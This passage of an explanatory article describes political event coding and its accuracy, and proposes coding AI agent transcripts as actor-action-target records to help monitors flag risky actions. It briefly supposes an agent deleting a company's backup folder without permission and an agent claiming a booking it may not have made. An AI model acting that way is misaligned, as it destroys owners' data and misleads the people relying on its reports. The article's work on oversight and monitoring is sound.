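# Coding AI agent transcripts as records of who did what to whom

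## What is event coding, and what does an AI agent's transcript contain?

Event coding turns written reports into short, structured records of who did what to whom. Political scientists developed it in the 1960s to follow conflict and diplomacy through the news, and they still use it to study and forecast wars, protests and negotiations. An event record names an actor (the party that acts), an action from a fixed list, and a target (the person, organisation, system or file the action is directed at). Most records also include a date.

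The Open Event Data Alliance's *PLOVER*, the home page of a current list of political actions, includes an example from 1997, when Agence France-Presse reported that Sudanese government forces had retaken a town in South Kordofan from the rebel Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA). The first row below gives the record. The second row applies the same format to an invented case involving an AI agent, which is a language model that runs commands and uses services to carry out a task. While doing maintenance on a company server, the agent issues the command `rm -r /srv/backups`, which deletes a folder and everything in it.

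| Source | Actor | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentence | Sudanese military | capture territory | SPLA |
| Agent's command | maintenance agent | delete files | backup folder |

Agent logs are far too long for people to read in full. Records like the one in the second row might help a monitor (a person or program that checks agent behaviour and flags what needs review) find the few actions that matter. This is still a proposal. Researchers have tested event coding on news for decades, but nobody seems to have published a test of a conflict-event list on agent logs.

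Even the Sudanese example involves choices. The Open Event Data Alliance asks whether the action should be a general "seize" or the narrower "capture territory", and whether the target is the SPLA, Sudanese rebels in general or the land itself. In the server example, a coder must likewise decide whether the agent deleted files or destroyed backups, and whether the target is the folder or the company that owns it. Broad categories are easier to apply consistently, but researchers can answer more questions with narrow ones, so the right level depends on what the records are for.

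### Why political scientists built event data

Two early projects, Charles McClelland's World Event Interaction Survey (WEIS) and Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), set the pattern by recording how governments treated one another, as newspapers reported it. Schrodt and Gerner (2000), in *Analyzing International Event Data*, trace most of this early work to the practical aim of using statistics for early warning of crises. The US State Department experimented with event data for a small set of states in 1971, the Pentagon's research agency funded a large crisis-forecasting project in the same decade, and National Security Council staff collected their own event data early in the Reagan years.

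WEIS contains about 90,000 events from *The New York Times* for 1966–77, sorted into 63 categories under 22 headings. COPDAB contains about 350,000 events for 1948–78 from a wider range of newspapers, with each event rated on a 16-step scale of cooperation and conflict.

Researchers usually analyse such records in aggregate. They give each kind of event a number (one standard scale puts a threat that specifies force at −7.0 and plain criticism at −2.2), add up the numbers by week, month or year, and plot the totals. The COPDAB series for American actions towards the Soviet Union stays negative from 1948 to 1962, hovers around zero after the Cuban Missile Crisis, turns positive in 1971 and peaks around the time of Nixon's resignation. Schrodt and Gerner acknowledge that any single event carries very little information and may be wrong, so it takes a large number of events to show a pattern.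 AI oversight cannot always rely on large numbers of events, because one deletion or one leaked password may be the whole incident.

The early data apparently did little for foreign policy. Schrodt and Gerner cite an analysis that blamed poor coordination with the analysts who were meant to use the data, a lack of convenient tools, and no guidance on combining event data with ordinary sources. New global collections stopped in the 1980s and resumed in the 1990s, when news became available in machine-readable form and software took over most of the coding.

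### CAMEO and PLOVER

A coding scheme's fixed list of actions is its ontology, and its codebook contains the written definitions and rules for applying that list. CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) became the standard ontology after WEIS. Schrodt and Yonamine (2012) explain in *Automated Coding of Very Large Scale Political Event Data* why a replacement seemed necessary. WEIS and COPDAB assumed a Cold War world in which sovereign states dealt with one another through diplomacy and military threats. WEIS had a single subcategory for military engagement that covered everything from a shot at a border patrol to the strategic bombing of cities. The old lists stayed in use because human coders could code only five to ten events an hour, which made recoding the old material impractical.

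CAMEO was planned as a six-month revision of WEIS but took almost three years. Its designers gave up some distinctions they wanted for theoretical reasons because coders could not draw them from the text. For example, coders could rarely tell a promise from an agreement in a news sentence unless the word "promise" appeared, so the designers merged the two categories. Similarly, a category for agent logs would be useful only if the logs contain the information a coder needs to assign it.

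CAMEO has 20 top categories and more than 200 codes in all, with longer codes subdividing shorter ones. *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) lists 14 as PROTEST, 142 as a hunger strike and 1423 as a hunger strike for rights. A researcher can therefore count all protests or only hunger strikes from the same records. The top categories are in a rough order, from neutral statements at 01 through growing cooperation up to 09, then growing conflict from 10 to 20.

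PLOVER (Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records) is a simpler successor to CAMEO. Its designers kept only CAMEO's top level, dropped the two categories for public statements and appeals, and moved the finer detail into separate fields for how an event happened and in what context. They hoped that fewer and more distinct categories would let human coders agree, which is what "verifiable" in the name refers to. The Alliance's draft has 18 categories, while Schrodt (2023), in *PLOVER Event Data Ontology*, lists 16: AGREE, CONSULT, SUPPORT, CONCEDE, COOPERATE, AID, RETREAT, REQUEST, ACCUSE, REJECT, THREATEN, PROTEST, SANCTION, MOBILIZE, COERCE and ASSAULT. Many users collapse these into four groups, according to whether an event is cooperation or conflict and whether it is verbal or material.

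### Direction and event mode

An event record has a direction. "A threatens B" and "B threatens A" contain the same parties and the same verb, and they describe different situations. Schrodt and Gerner show this with Reuters reports from the weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. These are seven of their ten records:

| Date (1990) | Actor | Target | WEIS code | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Iraq | Kuwait | 121 | charge |
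| 23 July | Iraq | Kuwait | 122 | denounce |
| 25 July | Iraq | Egypt | 054 | assure |
| 27 July | Iraq | Kuwait | 160 | warn |
| 31 July | Iraq | Kuwait | 182 | mobilise |
| 1 August | Kuwait | Iraq | 112 | refuse |
| 2 August | Iraq | Kuwait | 223 | military force |

In the data file, the second row is "900723 IRQ KUW 122". If the two country codes were swapped, it would mean that Kuwait denounced Iraq. The row for 1 August, when Kuwait turned down Iraqi demands for money and territory, is the only one here in which Kuwait acts toward Iraq. The first row could be miscoded in a different way. Reuters wrote that Saddam Hussein "launched an attack on Kuwait", but the attack was a speech about oil prices, so the right code is the one for an accusation.

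Some acts go in both directions. Under the CAMEO codebook, Ronald Reagan and Hosni Mubarak's agreement on the need for progress towards a Middle East settlement is coded as two records, with the actors reversed. Direction matters just as much in agent logs, because an agent may use the same tool and deal with the same parties whether it sends a customer file to an outside address or receives one from it.

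Event mode describes whether an action was planned, promised, attempted, completed, refused or ended. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a sentence from a real news report, in which Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist, staged a 24-hour hunger strike in prison to protest abuses by the security forces. He, Brandt and colleagues shortened that sentence and wrote two others with the same actor and target.

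| What Sidhoum does | PLOVER category | Group |
|---|---|---|
| announces that he will begin a hunger strike | THREATEN | verbal conflict |
| stages a hunger strike | PROTEST | material conflict |
| ends his hunger strike after negotiations | YIELD | material cooperation |

A keyword search for "hunger strike" returns all three sentences, although the last belongs on the cooperative side of the scheme. (YIELD comes from the version of PLOVER that He and colleagues use. Schrodt's list splits it into CONCEDE and RETREAT.)

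*Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification* (Hu, Skorupa Parolin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "event mode", building on looser guidance in the PLOVER codebook. Its example is American military aid to Israel, which Barack Obama might provide, plan to provide, stop or intend to stop. CAMEO gives each of the four a separate code, under aid, intent to cooperate, reduced relations and threats respectively. PLOVER uses "mode" differently, for a field that holds subtypes of an event, such as arrest and deportation under COERCE.

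GDELT Cloud, a data service that still publishes events under CAMEO numbers, distinguishes more crudely between what happened and what somebody said. It gives a threat a CAMEO code, however violent the threat, and puts physical violence that occurred into a separate scheme. That distinction would not be enough for an agent, which may write that it will delete a folder, try to delete it and get a "permission denied" error, or delete it. The folder's name appears in the log in all three cases, but the folder is gone only in the last.

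### What a transcript contains

An agent works in a loop. A program around the model, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model an instruction and a description of the available tools. The model then writes text, which often includes reasoning about the next step and sometimes a comment for the user. The text usually ends in a tool call, which is a request, with arguments, to run a command or use a service. The harness carries out the call and adds the result, such as a file's contents or an error message, to the text the model reads on its next turn. The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools or reaches some limit.

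The transcript is the stored sequence of these steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from January 2026, defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a 2025 post from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, similarly lists the task instruction, the agent's messages, the tool calls and whatever the tools return. For the deleted backups, a transcript would contain the maintenance instruction, any reason the agent gave for removing the folder, the `rm` command and the server's reply. That reply may well be blank, because `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds.

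A transcript omits any computation inside the model that never becomes text. It also omits the state of the world after the agent has finished, so Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. An event coded from that message therefore records only the agent's claim that it booked the flight. The result of the booking call is better evidence, and checking the database is better still.

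Access to these materials differs between parties. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) treat activity logs as one of three ways to learn who uses agents, and where, why and how, alongside agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. The deployer, the company that operates the agent, generally has all of the agent's outputs, while a company that provides one of the tools sees only the requests to its own service. The deployer can also see the agent's inputs but may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy. The log may then lack the instruction that explains an action.

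Agents produce a large volume of transcripts even in a laboratory. The AI Security Institute ran agents based on nine models through 71 hacking exercises and collected 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

We need a way to score event records, or any other monitoring method, to know whether the method can handle that volume. As a hypothetical example, suppose a log holds 1,000 tool calls, 20 of which delete data without permission, and a monitor flags 25 calls for review.

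| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deletion | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Any other call | 10 | 970 | 980 |

Precision is the share of the monitor's flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor finds, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definitions for news. Precision there is the proportion of coded events that are true, and recall is the proportion of true events that the coder identifies. Accuracy, the share of all calls that the monitor sorts correctly, is a poor guide when bad cases are rare. The monitor's accuracy in this example is 98.5%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would reach 98%.

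F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a monitor cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. When a scheme has many categories, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. A category with ten cases then counts as much as one with a thousand, so poor results on a rare but serious action noticeably lower the average.

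Many monitors give each call a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank bad calls above the others, whatever the cut-off. Pairing each of the 20 bad calls with each of the 980 others makes 19,600 pairs. If the bad call has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5.

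A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. At some cut-off, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 might catch 16 of the 20 bad calls but also flag a tenth of the harmless ones. With 98 false alarms, its precision would be 14%, meaning that only 14% of the calls it flagged were bad.

### What a monitor needs from a record

A monitor first needs to be able to search transcripts. A search for every deletion of backups should find the `rm` command, a click on a "remove" button and a request to a storage service, even though the three share almost no words. Records with separate fields for actor, action and target make this search possible if the coder filled them in correctly.

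The next step is to count the coded events. The AI Security Institute looked beyond average pass rates partly because they don't show why agents fail. In its hacking exercises, one agent refused the task in 10% of attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. An evaluator who saw only the failures might have attributed them to a lack of skill.

A monitor also has to compare one month with another, or one version of an agent with the next, so the categories must stay stable. GDELT Cloud treats its codes as a published contract with its customers. It adds and retires codes but never renames them.

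Finally, users of event data need to be able to trace each record back to its source. Schrodt and Gerner plotted Saudi actions towards the United States and found a very large hostile spike in 1996. It came from the Khobar Towers bombing, which the data set recorded as a Saudi attack on the United States because it had no separate codes for groups within a state. A reader with only the monthly totals would have concluded that Saudi Arabia, a US ally, had turned violent. Evaluators of AI agents have begun to build tools for this kind of check. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and test their interpretation against the transcript. Checking the source is often harder with news data. POLECAT, the main data set in the PLOVER scheme, comes without its source texts unless the user works for the US government,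 because publishers hold the rights. A company that keeps its own agents' transcripts doesn't have this problem, and can store the position of the original tool call with each record.

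## How does software turn a news report into an event record?

On 18 December 2007, *The New York Times* reported that "Iraqi leaders criticized Turkey on Monday for bombing Kurdish militants in northern Iraq". *A Practical Guide to Current Developments in Event Data* (Schrodt, 2017) uses this sentence to show what an event coder, whether a person or a program, should produce. The sentence describes two events, the leaders' criticism of Turkey and Turkey's bombing of the militants. Turkey is the target of the first and the actor in the second.

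| Actor | Code | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi government (IRQ GOV) | 111 | criticise | Turkey (TUR) |
| Turkey (TUR) | 223 | use military force | Kurdish rebels in Iraq (IRQKRD REB) |

The slides seem to mix two schemes, since 111 is the CAMEO code for criticism and 223 is the WEIS code for military force. Bombing from aircraft is 195 in the CAMEO definitions from Parus Analytics, Schrodt's firm.

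### Dictionary coders

KEDS (Kansas Event Data System), from the early 1990s, was the first practical automated coder, and TABARI is its open-source successor. Both rely on handwritten dictionaries. One dictionary links verb phrases to event codes and another links names to actor codes. A list of general roles, such as soldiers or ministers, supplements the names. Schrodt (2010), in *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data*, explains that TABARI automatically combines a country with a role, so "Philippine soldiers" becomes PHLMIL without an entry of its own. By 2010 the dictionaries contained about 15,000 verb phrases and 20,000 actor entries.

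Each verb has a list of patterns that change its meaning. In the examples that Schrodt (2010), in *Event Data Coding with TABARI*, gives for ACCEPT, the pattern `* DEMAND` has the code 080 (yield) and `REFUSED TO *` has 120 (reject). The asterisk stands for the verb. TABARI then works through a sentence in a fixed order:

1. It converts the text to capitals and removes most punctuation.
2. It labels every word that is in the dictionaries as an actor, a verb or another type, and ignores the rest.
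3. It groups compound names, replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for and drops subordinate clauses between commas.
4. It checks each remaining clause for verb phrases that match a pattern.
5. It takes the first actor in the sentence as the event's actor. The target is the first actor after the verb that has a different code.

These rules work for "criticized", because Iraqi leaders come first and Turkey follows the verb. For "bombing", they would wrongly record the Iraqi leaders as bombing the Kurdish militants, because the leaders are still the first actor in the sentence. TABARI's output names Turkey as the bomber, presumably because a more specific pattern overrode the default. Such a pattern can use `$` for the actor and `+` for the target, and each symbol picks the nearest actor on its side of the verb. An entry such as `$ FOR * +` under BOMB would pick Turkey, the nearest actor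 before "bombing", as the actor and the militants after it as the target. The same entry would wrongly make Turkey the bomber in "Iraq apologised to Turkey for bombing Kurdish villages".

Much of the work on a dictionary goes into exceptions like this. TABARI matches words by their first letters, so a pattern meant for "heading for" also matches "headquarters for". It codes Israel as an actor when it reads "Israeli-occupied West Bank", unless a special entry makes it skip the adjective. Boutros Boutros-Ghali needs one code for his years in Egypt's foreign ministry and another from January 1992, when he became UN Secretary-General. But dictionary coding is very fast. Schrodt's group coded 26 million sentences in about six minutes on a 14-processor cluster.

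PETRARCH, the next program in the series, starts from a full grammatical analysis, in which a separate parser breaks the sentence into a tree of nested phrases, with single words at the bottom and the whole sentence at the top. *PETRARCH 2* (Norris, 2016) shows how the second version works up the tree, using a report in which Israel said that a mortar bomb "was launched at it from the Gaza strip". The program identifies "was launched" as passive, finds the target in "at it", traces "it" back to Israel and finds the attacker in "from the Gaza strip". At this stage, the event is an attack by Gaza on Israel (code 190). The verb "said" is one level up, with Israel as its subject. A dictionary rule converts "A says B attacked" into "A accuses B", so the final record is an Israeli accusation against Gaza (code 112).

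PETRARCH-2 returns the event of the uppermost verb phrase, so the attack itself doesn't appear in the output. This is reasonable when the only evidence is one side's word. For the Iraqi sentence, the same procedure would presumably return the criticism and drop the bombing, although the article's next paragraph reports the Turkish attacks as fact.

PETRARCH-2 also combines the codes of verbs, which captures some differences in event mode. Its internal code for intending is 3000 and its code for giving aid is 0040, so "intends to help" becomes 3040, which the program translates back into CAMEO's 033. It codes "will not help" as a refusal.

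### The pipeline behind POLECAT

Halterman and colleagues built NGEC (New Generation Event Coder), which produces the POLECAT data set, to work without verb dictionaries. A dictionary cannot easily distinguish "an aid convoy rolled into town" from "an armored column rolled into town", but a language model trained on large amounts of text takes the surrounding words into account.

NGEC first determines which kinds of event a story reports. It has a separate classifier for each PLOVER category, a small language model that Halterman and colleagues trained further on hand-labeled stories. Each classifier scores the story, and NGEC reports only the categories with high scores. For the Iraqi story, the ACCUSE and ASSAULT classifiers should both give high scores. Simpler classifiers then add detail, such as whether an ACCUSE event is an allegation, an expression of disapproval or an investigation.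 At this point NGEC has the event types, but it has not identified the actors or located the passage that describes each event.

It finds the actors with a question-answering model, which takes a text and a question and returns the words that best answer it. Halterman and colleagues wrote questions for each type of event, such as "Who held a demonstration?" for protests. Similar questions for the Iraqi story might be:

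| Event | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ACCUSE | Who criticised someone? | Iraqi leaders |
| ACCUSE | Who did Iraqi leaders criticise? | Turkey |
| ASSAULT | Who carried out the airstrikes? | Turkey |
| ASSAULT | Who did Turkey bomb? | Kurdish militants |

The second and fourth questions contain answers from an earlier round. NGEC runs three rounds, which more than triples the computing time but noticeably improves the results, especially for targets. The model can return the same phrase for several questions. In a test sentence about Hindu nationalists who rioted against Muslim shops in Delhi, it answered "Muslim shops" to questions about both the rioters and the victims, with a score of at most 0.131 for the rioters and 0.755 for the victims. NGEC adds up the scores and finds the best overall assignment in which no phrase has two roles in the same event. Turkey can still be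 the target of the criticism and the actor in the bombing, because those are separate events.

NGEC processes up to the first 1,024 characters of a story, so it can use details from later sentences. The *Times* article later places the attacks in Dohuk Province on Sunday, which gives the bombing its own date and a more precise location than "northern Iraq". Makarov, Lorenzini and Kriesi (2016) note in *Constructing an Annotated Corpus for Protest Event Mining* that the older pattern-matching coders used the publication date. Those coders would date both events to Tuesday 18 December, one day late for the criticism and two days late for the bombing.

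The last task is actor resolution, which means deciding which real party a name or description refers to. For proper names, NGEC searches an offline copy of Wikipedia with about seven million articles, including the alternative names that redirect to each article. "President Obama" and "Barry Obama" both lead to Barack Obama, and the article's list of offices shows what position he held when the story appeared. For a general description such as "Iraqi leaders", which has no article, NGEC removes the nationality and turns the remaining words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. It compares this embedding with those of about 2,000 roles and job titles and assigns the code of the closest one if it is close enough.

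"Kurdish militants" is harder to code because "Kurdish" does not identify a state. TABARI's code, IRQKRD, labels the militants as Iraqi, but the sentence only places them in Iraq. NGEC does not use the rest of the story to resolve a name, so it may not match "Chamber of Deputies" to the right country's parliament.

### Testing statements from the codebook

Natural-language inference is the task of deciding whether one text implies another. A model trained for this can classify events without being trained on labelled news stories. Hu and colleagues turned definitions from the codebook into short statements with blanks for the two parties, such as "___ accused ___ of something" and "___ launched military strikes against ___". Their program, ZSP, fills in the blanks and uses the model to score how strongly the news sentence implies each statement.

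The model also tests direction, so "Turkey launched military strikes against Kurdish militants" should score high on the Iraqi sentence, and the same statement with the names swapped should score low. ZSP doesn't find the parties itself. The Iraqi sentence names three, which makes six ordered pairs, but only two of those pairs have an event in the records above. The scheme has no category for "no event", so another program or a person must first rule out the other four pairs.

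ZSP then follows a decision tree with three levels. At the first level, it scores 76 statements in the past tense, about five per category, and keeps the few best candidates. The second level checks event mode. Hu and colleagues added it after testing a sentence about Indonesian students who said they would hold mass demonstrations. The statement that the students "protested" scored 92.5 out of 100, although no protest had taken place, and the statement that they "threatened to protest" scored 97.3, which gave the right category, THREATEN.

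Hu and colleagues worked out how the category changes with the mode. For the Turkish airstrikes, the possibilities would be:

| Statement | PLOVER category |
|---|---|
| Turkey launched strikes against Kurdish militants | ASSAULT |
| Turkey threatened to launch strikes against Kurdish militants | THREATEN |
| Turkey reduced strikes against Kurdish militants | YIELD |
| Turkey promised to reduce strikes against Kurdish militants | AGREE |

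At the third level, a few rules from the codebook choose between overlapping event types. The most important gives physical conflict priority over verbal conflict, so a protest to demand reforms counts as PROTEST and not REQUEST. But if the model wrongly gave a high score to "Iraqi leaders launched military strikes against Turkey", this rule would discard the correct answer, ACCUSE. Another rule takes two points off the score for CONSULT, because a statement such as "the troops visited the town" is technically true of an invasion.

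Lefebvre and Stoehr (2022), in *Rethinking the Event Coding Pipeline with Prompt Entailment*, use a language model to suggest words for what happened. They add an incomplete sentence such as "People were ___" to a news report, collect the 30 most likely words for the blank, and use an inference model to select those that follow from the report. For "Several demonstrators were injured", the suggestions include "arrested", "killed" and "injured", and the selected words are "injured", "wounded" and "hurt". This identifies what happened but not who did it to whom. For the Iraqi sentence, the method might well identify that people were killed without connecting the death to Turkey.

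### Putting the codebook in a prompt

A general-purpose language model can also work directly from the category definitions. Hu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompt described the task, defined 15 numbered PLOVER categories in a sentence or more each, and repeated the rule that physical conflict comes before verbal conflict. The definitions also covered event mode. For example, AGREE included any cooperative act that a sentence reported in the future tense. A list of news sentences followed, usually fewer than 50, each with its actor and target tagged. The model had to return a category number for every sentence.

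The Iraqi sentence would appear in such a list twice, once with the tags on Iraqi leaders and Turkey, where the right answer is 8 (ACCUSE), and once with the tags on Turkey and the Kurdish militants, where it is 15 (ASSAULT). As with ZSP, somebody else has already found the parties and decided which one acted on the other, so this set-up tests only part of event coding. A current model could presumably find the parties as well, but that would need a separate test.

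Some of the practical problems came from the models of the time. GPT-3.5 invented categories, so the prompt asked for numbers instead of names. It also performed worse when Hu and colleagues gave it longer definitions with more advice on borderline cases, while GPT-4 improved with the advice. Both models are several generations old, and later ones handle much longer instructions, so these difficulties are weak evidence of what a codebook prompt can do in 2026.

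### What happens when the ontology changes

Suppose PLOVER's editors moved air raids from ASSAULT to a new category, AIRSTRIKE. The Iraqi sentence would need a new code, and each method would need different work.

| Method | What someone has to write | Nearest figure for the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | patterns for every common way of describing an air raid | 15 students took 750 hours to translate 9,000 verb patterns into Arabic |
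| NGEC | labels for example stories, and new questions about the actor and target | 1,000 labels for a scheme with 12 event types; under an hour for the questions |
| Inference | a statement about airstrikes, its future form, and a rule that ranks it above other strikes | a few days for a whole scheme |
| Prompt | a definition, with a note on the boundary with ASSAULT | none reported |

In a dictionary-based system, a new event category has no effect until somebody writes patterns for it. Even that may not be enough, because PETRARCH-2, as Schrodt points out, has parts of CAMEO written into the program itself. New actors are easier to add. Schrodt estimates that adding the common militant groups or gangs of one region takes a day or two.

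The NGEC figures come from a trial on a data set of political violence in Pakistan. Halterman and colleagues used 1,000 of its nearly 30,000 hand-coded events to train a new classifier. Training took about five minutes, which doesn't include labeling because the labels already existed. A researcher with a new coding scheme would have to produce them, and Hu and colleagues report that a data set of about 1,000 examples typically takes more than several months. The trial also used the annotators' short summaries instead of the original newspaper articles, which made the task easier.

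Lefebvre and Stoehr estimate that the usual process of event coding takes about 800 hours, split evenly between writing the codebook, collecting texts, labelling them and building the software. They estimate about 300 hours for their own method. These are rough guesses from experience, but a reduction is plausible because inference and prompting let the person who writes the definitions change the coder directly. The results of both methods still need checking. Hu and colleagues found that building test sets took far longer than writing the statements, and even a one-minute change to a prompt needs a fresh set of correct answers to test it on.

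### From single records to totals

Several newspapers and agencies would report the Turkish raid, and some would update their stories during the day, so the coder would produce many copies of the same event. Schrodt's group removed some duplicates before coding by deleting stories whose first 48 characters matched. After coding, they applied a "one-a-day" filter, which keeps one record for each combination of date, actor, target and event code. In their data on the Middle East, the filter consistently removed about 20% of the events.

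The filter can both remove real events and leave duplicates. If Turkey bombed the same militants three times on Sunday, the filter would keep only one of the raids. If two reports of a single raid were coded differently, one as an air attack and the other as a general attack, the filter would keep both records and the raid would count twice. The raid would also count twice if two papers reported it on different days and the coder used the dates of publication. In 2010 Schrodt argued that the filter improves the data on balance, because periods of heavy fighting are obvious anyway. By 2017 he was calling it "a really bad idea except for the alternative of not filtering". Some forecasters may prefer to keep the duplicates, since editors repeat the stories they consider important. In an agent's log, by contrast, ten identical delete commands normally mean that the agent issued the command ten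 times.

Researchers then group the records by actor and target, usually by month, and keep the two directions apart. They may count the events in each pair, often under the four headings of verbal or material cooperation and conflict, or add up scores as analysts did with the early data, on a scale from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). On the CAMEO scale that Parus Analytics publishes, a criticism is worth −2.0 and a demand −5.0. If we give the airstrike the minimum of −10, the two events from the Iraqi sentence become:

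| Actor and target | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi government → Turkey | 1 verbal conflict | −2 |
| Turkey → Kurdish rebels in Iraq | 1 material conflict | −10 |

Adding up scores treats five criticisms as equal to one bombing. It also lets cooperation cancel out conflict, so a total near zero may mean a quiet month or one with both aid and fighting. Counting the events under each of the four headings avoids both problems, but it treats every event under a heading as equally serious.

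The choice of actors also affects the record. Many studies compare whole countries, so a researcher would shorten IRQKRD REB to IRQ for them. The second row would then record a Turkish attack on Iraq, much as the Khobar Towers bombing became a Saudi attack on the United States. Lockheed Martin's team, which used TABARI for a Pentagon forecasting project, was developing a display that let users trace coded events back to the original text.

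## How often are automated event codes right?

Researchers usually test an automated event coder by comparing its codes with human codes, so every score depends on how accurate the human coders were. Schrodt, in *A Practical Guide to Generating Event Data*, puts human error at about 25% in long projects, even when coders are more than 90% accurate just after training. The figure comes from a list of lessons the field had learned by 2008 and is best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb. Schrodt also suspects that true human accuracy is much worse than the 80% that projects usually claim. People get tired and bored, and when a project runs for years, new teams gradually come to apply the same codebook differently.

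Specialists disagree too. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) describes a data set for which people coded 471 narratives of international crises, sentence by sentence. Agreement on labels was 31% among undergraduates and 65% among the graduate students and postgraduates who had helped to write the codebook. It reached 73% after the project dropped labels that no expert had chosen or that too few coders supported. Coders agreed more on broad questions (75–80%) than on the most detailed ones (50–60%). Some of the disagreement was not due to carelessness. For example, one coder may record a threat to do something where another records a promise not to do it, and both may have understood the sentence.

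### Software against students

In *An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data* (2003), King and Lowe reported what they believed was the first independent evaluation of an event coder. They used news about the break-up of Yugoslavia to test the VRA Reader, a commercial program that sorts the opening sentences of Reuters reports into 157 kinds of event.

Interesting events are rare in this material. Among 45,000 coded events, the program found 10,605 neutral comments, 35 threats of military attack and four apologies. A random sample small enough to check by hand would contain almost no threats. King and Lowe therefore sampled up to five sentences from each category the program had assigned, plus 25 in which it had found an actor or target but no event. Eight graduate students coded all 711 sentences and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one answer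 for each.

A sample like this shows how many of the program's "threats" really are threats, which is precision. King and Lowe wanted to know how many real threats the program codes as threats, which is recall. They got from one to the other with Bayes's theorem:

P(program's code | true category) = P(true category | program's code) × P(program's code) ÷ P(true category)

Precision and recall can differ widely. Suppose that all 35 of the program's threats are real, but that 1% of its 10,605 neutral comments are also threats. The program has then found 35 threats and missed about 106, so its precision is 100% and its recall is about 25%. A sample of five neutral comments would include a missed threat only about one time in twenty, so King and Lowe's estimates for individual rare categories are rough. Their averages over many categories are more reliable.

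They also gave the 711 sentences to three undergraduates who had read the program's documentation but had never coded events before.

| Share correct | Program | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| Exact category, all categories counted equally | 26% | 32%, 23%, 26% |
| Exact category, common categories counted more | 52% | 48%, 35%, 42% |
| Broad category, common categories counted more | 65% | 70%, 53%, 64% |
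| Noticing an event when there is one | 93% | 94%, 80%, 90% |
| Noticing that a sentence has no event | 23% | 100%, 97%, 92% |

The program chose categories about as accurately as the students, who were not very accurate themselves. It was far worse than they were at recognising sentences that reported no event, and coded about three-quarters of them as events. King and Lowe thought this did little harm, because few news reports contain no events and the invented events did not favour any particular category. An agent's log is different, since most entries may contain nothing a monitor is looking for. The test also took the actors and targets as given, so the scores cover only the "did what" part of an event record.

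### How many protest records were real protests?

A program can code a sentence correctly and still record events poorly, for instance if the sentence describes a ten-year-old protest. In *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events*, a short *Science* article, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) tested two automated global data sets for such problems. GDELT (Global Data on Events, Language and Tone) relied on dictionaries. ICEWS (Integrated Crisis Early Warning System), which Lockheed Martin maintained, had recently begun to use machine learning.

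Wang and colleagues first tested reliability, meaning whether projects with similar aims produce similar data. They compared protest records from GDELT and ICEWS with those from two other datasets. People coded the Gold Standard Report (GSR) by hand from Latin American and international newswires, while the University of Illinois's SPEED combined human and automated coding. The datasets' totals could reasonably differ, but their counts should have risen and fallen together.

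| Data sets compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT and GSR | average correlation in Latin America | 0.222 |
| ICEWS and GSR | average correlation in Latin America | 0.229 |
| ICEWS and GDELT | average correlation in Latin America | 0.317 |
| SPEED and GDELT | protests recorded on the same day | 17.2% |
| SPEED and ICEWS | protests recorded on the same day | 10.3% |

With a correlation of 0.222, one series accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Agreement improved when Wang and colleagues used weekly or monthly counts, and both automated systems recorded the surge of protest in Venezuela in early 2014. The low figures could be due to coding errors, but also to the projects' use of different newspapers and news agencies.

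To test validity, Wang and colleagues checked whether each GDELT record stood for a separate, real protest. GDELT supplies a web address for most of its events, so they could go back to the articles. They began with 431,549 protest records, of which 344,481 had a working address. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 records that seemed very likely to be about a current protest. A trained classifier then labelled only 49.5% of these as actual protests, rejecting planned protests and stories that were not about protests. Human coders checked 1,000 records and got a similar result.

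Wang and colleagues conclude that 21% of GDELT's valid addresses lead to a true protest. (Accepting 49.5% of 113,932 records leaves about 56,400, which is 16% of 344,481, so the published 21% presumably uses another base, such as distinct addresses.) Either figure often understates coding accuracy. If ten newspapers reported one march and GDELT coded all ten reports correctly, the ten records would count as one success and nine failures. But for a researcher counting marches, the nine extra records are errors.

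ICEWS did much better. About 80% of its keyword-filtered events were protests, and duplicates made up less than 20% of its records. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in both data sets for the other 19 top-level categories.

These results are for software whose basic methods were already more than 20 years old in 2016. Better language models should produce fewer plainly wrong codes. They will not remove duplicates unless the system also works out which reports describe the same event, and neither GDELT nor ICEWS was designed to do that.

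### What the data sets missed

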